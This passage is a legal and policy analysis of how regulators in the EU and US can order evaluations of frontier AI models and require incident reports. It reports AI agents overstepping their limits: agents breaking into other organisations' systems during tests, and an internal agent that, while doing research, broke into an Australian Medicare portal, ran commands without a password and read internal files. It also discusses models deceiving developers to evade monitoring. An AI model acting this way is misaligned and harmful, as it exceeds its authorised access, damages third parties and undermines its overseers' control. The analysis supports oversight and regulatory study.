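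The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties with the help of a panel of independent scientists. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can alert the office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it belongs in the strict class. The alert must give facts and reasons. According to *Recital 163*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, such alerts are meant to lead to follow-ups such as investigations.

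The office can then use a series of powers, and the evidence it needs varies a good deal between them.

| What the Commission wants to do | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| Ask for documents | A legal basis and a purpose |
| Evaluate a model to check compliance | The information it has already requested is not enough |
| Evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk | The model is in the strict class |
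| Ask the developer to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Keep a model off the market for the time being | An urgent risk of serious damage, and what looks at first sight like a breach of the Act |

The European Commission's *Article 91* covers requests for documents, and its *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. When the ground is systemic risk, the office does not need an alert or any evidence that the particular model is dangerous, but it has to consult a board of national representatives and give reasons when it asks for access. The American EPA needed more than this to order tests of a chemical under its original powers. The office's power is closer to the EPA's newer power over "high-priority" chemicals, where the classification already provides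 a reason for suspicion.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it can request mitigation measures, but the clause on withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Judges would probably not conclude that withdrawal needs less evidence than mitigation, because they would apply proportionality and the case law on the precautionary principle, which forbids measures based on a purely hypothetical risk.

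The last row of the table, on temporary bans, comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July to organise its own procedures. This leaves the ban open to challenge. The Act let the Commission lay down arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine, and a developer could argue that a temporary ban is neither. Once the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can see the documents they mention and has at least 21 days to reply, but the Commission can impose a temporary ban before it sends those findings.

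### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates its first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that developers with models in the strict class had to answer further questions about their evaluation duties.

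In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the requests followed advice from the scientific panel, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had called to a meeting on 9 October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that lawyers immediately disputed whether the Act applies.

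The lawyers have the definition on their side. It excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the break-ins happened during tests. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during testing, but that it does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The exclusion contains no such condition. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have complained that the rules leave the testing phase uncovered, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

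A better argument for the Commission is the evaluation duty itself, which covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as its sale. A company that already sells a model in the strict class may therefore have to explain how it controlled that model in its laboratory. This argument would not cover a new model that the company has never released. The Commission may soon have to choose an argument. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

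### What American legislators have settled

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. California does not require an independent audit or specify which tests developers must run.

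The legislature also defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped with a biological weapon or carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore settles who has to report and which dangers they have to consider. A state attorney general who sues a developer has to prove that it did not publish its framework, did not follow it, or misled the public about the risk, but not that the model is dangerous. But the law leaves the quality of the tests to the developer, so a company can comply by setting a lenient danger threshold and keeping to it.

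New York nearly gave courts a much harder question to decide. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the same phrase over which the CPSC lost its foam ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer bans the release of such models.

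The federal government has moved the other way. In 2023 President Biden used a 1950 law on defence production to order developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme and bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part. Trump firmly opposes regulating the industry, according to the New Indian Express. To order specified evaluations, an American agency would almost certainly need a new law from Congress, since courts no longer defer to agencies that claim new powers under old statutes.

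### One rule under four tests

Suppose a legislature passes such a law, and the regulator adopts a rule requiring every developer above California's two size limits to run a written virology test and a set of simulated hacking tasks before releasing a new model. The developer must also give the regulator the results before release, but can then release the model whatever the results are.

An expert for the industry objects that the tests do not predict real harm, citing a laboratory trial of 153 novices that found no statistically significant benefit from AI.

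Under the American standard for test rules, the regulator needs a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting that the models are dangerous and that people are exposed to the danger. It has the Hugging Face break-in as evidence for hacking and the virology scores for biology. The trial does not make the suspicion merely theoretical, because it was too small to rule out a sizeable effect and tested only novices and older models. In *Ausimont*, the judges thought that attacks like his on the existing studies strengthened the case for better ones.

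The expert's other point is a greater threat to the rule, because the American law on chemicals also requires tests to be necessary to supply missing data, and a test unrelated to harm would supply none. But a test that predicts harm poorly can still be useful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models would give an attacker real help, and that the test flags 90 of them along with 270 of the 900 harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one about 1.6 per cent. The regulator would know which models to examine more closely, even though most of them would turn out to be harmless.

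The test would be worthless only if it flagged dangerous and harmless models equally often. The trial cannot show that, because it compared people with and without AI, not models with high and low scores. The regulator still needs its own reason to think that scores and harm are connected. That reason is easy to give for hacking, where the simulated task closely resembles the real crime. For virology, the regulator should admit that a written test measures only knowledge, and say how it will respond to a high score, for example by ordering a laboratory study.

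The rule would struggle under the significant-risk standard from the Benzene case, which would require the regulator to show that the risk was more likely than not significant. The regulator's best figure for biology comes from the survey of specialists, whose answers implied at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. Spread over eight billion people, that is a lifetime risk of about one in 95,000 each, far below the one in a thousand that American regulators have used as a benchmark for workers. The regulator could fairly reply that an epidemic might kill many millions, and that a sudden catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades. Still, the figure is based on guesses, and the specialists thought that safeguards would remove nearly all of the extra risk.

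The same standard also requires the rule to reduce the risk, and testing alone does not make anyone safer. Even the hacking tests, which have much better evidence behind them, would face that problem. A legislature that wants evaluations should therefore give the regulator a separate power to require tests, with a lower threshold, as Congress did for chemicals.

An EU court would ask whether the risk was more than hypothetical. The risk from hacking plainly is, and the risk from biology probably is too, since Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that one of its models had crossed the company's own danger threshold for weapons. Under *Pfizer*, if the regulator rejects its official committee's advice, its reasons must match the scientific quality of that advice. The industry's expert does not have the committee's status, but under the titanium dioxide ruling the regulator cannot leave out a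 relevant factor, and a randomised trial of hands-on work surely is one. The regulator should explain in writing why the trial does not settle the matter. It should also estimate what the tests would cost, since the Commission lost the fipronil case because it had not made such an assessment.

Under the British tests for experts, being paid by the industry would lower the weight of this expert's evidence without disqualifying him, and it would not affect the trial itself. His report would lose more weight if he told the court that the trial found "no effect" and left out that it was too small to detect a moderate one, or that the researchers' pooled estimate favoured AI. He should also address the developers' own research, including the Anthropic study in which people drafted better weapons plans with its model. If he covers all this and still concludes that the virology test is a poor guide,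 the regulator has to answer him on the merits. The regulator's experts should face the same tests, since many of them work for organisations that run evaluations and would gain business from a rule that requires evaluations.

So the order to run tests should survive under a testing standard or in an EU court, though the case is stronger for hacking than for biology. Under the significant-risk standard, a court could well strike it down.

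### If the rule blocks release

A rule that delays a model's release until the developer submits its test results is still a test rule, though the delay burdens the developer. Two months of testing would take up a sixth of the life of a model that is replaced after a year. A rule that forbids the release of any model above a certain score is a restriction and requires much stronger evidence.

With the invented figures, three out of four blocked models would be harmless. A 25 per cent chance of danger would not meet a "more likely than not" standard, so the regulator would need a statute that lets it weigh the harm a block prevents against its cost. The laboratory trial would now be strong evidence for the industry, because the regulator has the burden of persuasion and an inconclusive result counts against it. The EPA's defeat over asbestos suggests that the regulator would have to explain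 why milder measures, such as stronger safeguards or a release limited to vetted customers, were not enough.

The same trial would help the regulator if the legislature required developers to prove that their models were safe. The developer would have to run a much larger trial, and the model might be obsolete before the results arrived. For biology, this requirement could amount to a ban. Legislators could avoid that by accepting evidence that is quicker to gather, such as a finding that skilled outside testers had failed to get past the model's protections.

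The case for a block is stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Anyone can copy published weights, so a later recall achieves little, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards or switch the model off. Irreversibility also helped justify the antibiotic ban in *Pfizer*.

A developer's own statements may matter most. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen as saying that warnings from AI companies could be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A court would not treat a chief executive's interview as proof, but a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold it has published would find it hard to argue that the test is meaningless.

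| Standard | Order to run the tests | Ban on releasing models that score too high |
|---|---|---|
| American testing standard | Likely to stand, more safely for hacking | Not enough to support a ban |
| Significant risk | At serious risk, because a test alone reduces no danger | Possible for hacking, unlikely for biology |
| EU non-hypothetical risk | Likely to stand | Possible if the regulator weighs costs and milder measures |
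| Developer must prove safety | Seldom needed, because the developer has to test anyway | Likely to stand where the evidence is thin |

### Who runs the tests

Critics of mandatory evaluations point out that the regulator will depend on the companies it regulates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the Commission's enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge whether developers comply without reliable information. The office has about 125 staff, which Benifei has said is nowhere near enough. Access to models is another weakness. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, and that an official admitted this could happen again.

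Independent evaluators are the usual answer. The Commission's July regulation lets it demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights. The Commission can also order the developer to turn off logs of what the testers did, which makes it harder to train the next model on the test questions. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice.

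Independent evaluators are hard to find because few people can test frontier models well and many of them have worked for a developer. Strictly barring anyone with past developer contracts would leave the regulator with inexperienced testers. It makes more sense to require evaluators to disclose these contracts, to use more than one team, and to have the regulator choose the evaluators while the developer pays a fee. An evaluator whom the developer both chooses and pays has a reason to please it.

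### Peer review and tests that go out of date

Peer review takes months, and a result can be out of date before it is published, as the laboratory trial was. A regulator can save time by having specialists review the method once, before anyone uses it. For each new model, a second team then only has to check that the testers followed the method and recorded the results correctly. Mr Justice Green's tests allow this, since he did not demand peer review where there was no time for it. Reviewers of biological tests would have to work confidentially, because published questions could help an attacker and end up in training data.

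Fixed tests also go out of date, and the virology scores rose years sooner than specialists had expected. Once every new model scores above a danger threshold, the test no longer helps the regulator tell them apart. The American Enterprise Institute prefers to start with mandatory transparency for this reason, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The EU's phrase "state of the art" stays current longer than a list of tests, but it gives developers less warning of what the regulator will accept. The FDA's e-cigarette cases show how much litigation that can cause.

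As a compromise, the list of tests could lapse after 18 months unless the regulator renewed it with fresh evidence that the tests still distinguish between models. The regulator would then bear the burden of proof again at each renewal, and the industry's expert would have a set date for presenting new trials. But if the duty to evaluate lapsed along with the list, a regulator that was short of staff or under political pressure could end it by doing nothing. It would be safer for only the list to expire and a general duty to evaluate to remain in force.

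Some researchers propose safety cases instead. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them from offshore oil platform operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. An AI developer would have to identify the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and show, using current tests, why each one won't happen. A company whose expert thinks the virology test is useless could leave it out and offer something better.

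Safety cases are a good answer to outdated tests, but they make the regulator more dependent on the developer. The developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and knows the system better than the official who reads it. A regulator with few specialists might approve a polished document without finding a gap in its argument. Specified tests are easier for a small staff to check, but they go out of date. A regulator could require outside evaluators to run a short list of tests on every model, and require the developer to explain any bad result in a safety case.

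## What triggers a duty to report AI incidents and what the reports prove

Evaluations find only the problems that testers think to look for. To learn about the others, a regulator can order companies to report what goes wrong. A reporting rule has its own evidence standard, which is how strongly a company must suspect a link between its product and a harm before it has to tell the government. The company decides in private whether that standard is met, and reporting is usually against its interest.

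### What older laws ask companies to suspect

American companies have had to make such reports for decades.

| Product | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance presents a substantial risk of injury | 30 days |
| Consumer products | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate |
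| Medical devices | Information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 30 days |
| Drugs in trials | A "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused a serious and unexpected reaction | 15 days, or 7 for a death or a threat to life |

The chemical wording, though it sounds the most demanding, refers to a conclusion about risk, so a company with a worrying rat study may have to report it even if nobody has fallen ill. Device makers must report on a weaker suspicion, but it is usually about an actual injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

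For drug trials, the FDA defines a "reasonable possibility" as evidence to suggest that the drug caused a reaction. One case of a rare liver injury that drugs are known to cause can be enough. One heart attack in an elderly patient usually isn't, because elderly people have heart attacks anyway. The company has to report heart attacks once it finds they are more common among patients taking the drug than among those who aren't.

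All these standards require less than proof of cause because a company sees the first cases long before anyone can prove what caused them. Each company also sees only its own cases, while the regulator can compare reports from several. A mistaken report also costs much less than a missed defect. If a mistaken report takes $20,000 of staff time and missing the first sign of a real defect costs $2 million, the calculation used to set the threshold for a ban makes a report worthwhile when the chance of a real link is above about 1 per cent.

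The reporting threshold can still be too low. Drug companies used to send the FDA many reports of serious events with little sign that the drug was responsible, and the agency tightened its definition of a reportable event in 2010 partly for that reason. Useless reports take up staff time, and an official who has to read a thousand of them may miss an important one.

### Keeping a report from becoming an admission

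Companies also worry that a report will help people sue them. The FDA's rules on medical devices and drug trials therefore state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm. The CPSC lets a company deny, in the report itself, that its product is defective. Congress gave more protection to hospitals, which must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. Private plaintiffs cannot use a hospital's report in a civil case unless the hospital knew it was false.

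The European Commission has similarly made clear that reporting an AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. California and New York include no such statement in the reporting sections of their AI laws. They exempt the reports from public-records requests, which keeps journalists and competitors from getting them but does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding one in a lawsuit.

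A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to write as little as possible, and both states require very little. A report must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

### The AI rules and their deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. A separate rule, the European Commission's *Article 73*, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The table's entries for the American laws follow the California text in the legal database CounselStack and the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting*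 (2026).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | In use, backed by a duty the Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Becoming aware that the model was involved, or suspecting it "with reasonable likelihood" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
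| EU Article 73, high-risk systems | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Becoming aware of the incident | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or having facts that support a "reasonable belief" | 72 hours |

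Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The delay to Article 73 comes from a wider postponement of the EU's duties on high-risk systems. Before the postponement, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the article, describing the reports as an early warning system. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), expected the guidance to apply from August 2026.

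A short deadline achieves little if the definition of an incident is narrow. According to the definitions in CounselStack, California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage, comes about and causes harm.
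- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that New York and Illinois use the same definition, and that three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm. They doubt that the law obliged OpenAI to report even the break-in at Hugging Face. They mainly object that nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or how dangerous it has become, without information that the report is supposed to provide. The older American laws avoid this serious flaw by requiring only a suspicion, but New York's "reasonable belief" standard does not, because the developer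 must still believe that the incident meets every part of the definition.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI had another incident in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, but did not know about it until August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

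OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

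California's law covers OpenAI. In January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) named it as the only publicly known "large frontier developer". A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email. An analysis for the California State Assembly had described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would have passed before OpenAI knew about it. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives companies more time if they don't look for incidents.

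OpenAI probably had no duty to report to California. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. The task was research, so OpenAI could hardly call it a test designed to provoke deception. But the published accounts describe an agent that tricked a government server, and none suggests that it hid anything from its developer. OpenAI could also argue that reading files on a statistics portal does not show a higher risk of mass casualties. Reports to the state are confidential, so the public would not know if OpenAI had filed one.

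If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, OpenAI's reporting deadline would have been 15 August, 72 hours after the latest date on which it could have formed a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The company could have made the same objections, because New York uses the same definition.

**The EU.** OpenAI signed the code, so a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due five days after it learned of its model's involvement, by 17 August. It could have disputed this in several ways:

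- The code doesn't say what makes a breach "serious", and the agent seems to have read no patient records.
- If the code and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. The Act's list of serious incidents covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but not break-ins as such.
- The server was in Australia, and the Act is concerned with risks to the EU.
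- The agent was an internal one, so the Act's exclusion for research models might apply. The Commission could answer with *Recital 115*, which explains that developers should report incidents caused by "the development or use of the model".

The argument about break-ins is the best of these. A break-in could still be a serious incident if it badly damaged property or violated privacy rights, but the Commission would have to show that this one did.

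The date would be harder to dispute, since OpenAI had the incident on file by 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The code allows a developer to leave gaps in its initial report if it discloses them, but the developer must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. California does not define "discovering", so a company there might argue that it discovers an incident only when its lawyers decide that the event meets the legal definition. The FDA's device rules mostly prevent that argument, because a manufacturer generally counts as aware of an injury as soon as any employee is.

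The device rule on malfunctions would also have suited this case better than any of the AI rules. OpenAI would have had to ask whether an agent that breaks into a health agency's server would be likely to cause serious harm if it did so again. People can disagree about that too, but they don't first have to establish whether the agent was deceptive. The EU code mentions "near misses", but asks for data on them only as part of a report on a serious incident.

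None of these duties would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which had to repair the portal. The reports go to an office in California, New York or Brussels. New York's office may pass a report to other government bodies, and Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share information with other countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

The Australian government also lost time. Services Australia received the email in an inbox for public tip-offs, and its staff read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but said the investigation would also examine why the government had not noticed the breach itself. A reporting law should also require governments to name a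 contact who is always on duty.

### Why raw counts mislead

A single well-documented report can prove that something is possible. The Medicare agent broke in while doing ordinary work, unlike the Hugging Face agents, which were taking a hacking test. The Medicare case is still weaker evidence about released models, because that agent lacked their safeguards.

A report is much weaker evidence of how often something happens. Suppose two developers, Firm A and Firm B, report to the same regulator for a year.

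| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 40 | 10 |
| Agent runs in the year | 200 million | 100 million |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of its incidents that the firm finds | 80% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Actual incidents per million runs | 0.25 | 1 |

B's agents cause four times as many incidents per run as A's, but A searches its records carefully and B hardly looks. As a result, A looks four times as dangerous as B by raw count, and twice as dangerous after adjusting for usage. If the regulator publishes only the counts, it punishes A for its diligence and gives A a reason to search less next year. The FDA has the same problem with medical devices, and warns readers of its public database that the reports alone cannot establish how often events happen or which device is safer.

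In practice, nobody knows the figures in the fourth row. A regulator could estimate them by having auditors search a random sample of each firm's runs. In 10 million of B's runs, the auditors would expect to find one incident if B's reports were complete, and ten if the true rate were one per million. People cannot read 10 million records, so the auditors would need software to search them, which OpenAI's review shows is feasible. But the software would miss anything its designers had not thought of, and if both firms used similar software, the comparison would not reveal what it missed.

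Even when incident rates have been perfectly audited, a regulator should compare them only across similar kinds of runs, because agents with free access to the internet have more chances to cause harm than agents that summarise documents. It should also count incidents by the date they happened, which the state laws and the EU code require companies to report. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while rechecking old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Charting reports by month would put the break-in in September, and might suggest that agents were getting worse when the company was only searching harder.

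### Incidents that nobody reports

Under-reporting is common even where the harm is visible and the duty to report is long established. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side-effect reporting in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. Much of that reporting relied on busy doctors, and a developer with complete records should do better. But the developer may be the only one who can notice an incident. In the Medicare case, the agency whose server the agent had entered noticed nothing for nearly three months.

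Information is also divided between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while users know how they use a model but may know little about its faults. If a bank's AI agent sends money to the wrong accounts, the bank may treat it as an ordinary error, and the developer may never hear of it. To close this gap, the EU code has developers check police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and tell customers where to report incidents.

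A developer may also have no proper system for reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which compared companies' practices in November 2025, found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI, though the company may have had one that it did not publish. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law requires a developer to report only what its own risk assessments find, the developer has a reason to assess less. They recommend setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies are not punished for assessing their risks.

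### Using reports to support a rule

A regulator needs only a reasonable suspicion to order tests, and a few solid reports can supply it. For the plastics gases, the EPA used records of leaks to show that workers might be exposed. A regulator could use the Medicare report in the same way to support a rule that orders developers to test how their agents behave on ordinary tasks.

Reports alone are much weaker support for a restriction that depends on the size of the risk. A court rejected the CPSC's cancer estimate for foam because complaints had skewed its sample of homes. A regulator that extrapolated a national estimate from incident reports would make much the same mistake, because reports cover only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to report. It would do better to use the reports to decide what to measure, and then take a random sample.

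From January 2027, California must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed. If the summary lists few or none, developers will probably cite it as proof that the danger is hypothetical. It would prove very little, because the Medicare break-in does not have to appear in it, and the one at Hugging Face may not have to either. A low count is evidence of safety only if the definition covers the incidents in question and somebody has checked that the developers looked for them. If auditors searched 10 million random runs with reliable software and found no incidents, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 per million, and a regulator that still claimed a higher rate would need a good explanation.

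American judges generally expect an agency to publish the evidence behind a rule, as the EPA learned in the quail case, so an agency that relied on confidential incident reports would be open to challenge on that ground. New York's law adds to the difficulty because its annual summaries do not begin until 2028 and must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's security. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring developers to file a second, publishable version of each report with the date, the type of system affected, what the model did, and how many similar runs the firm had searched.
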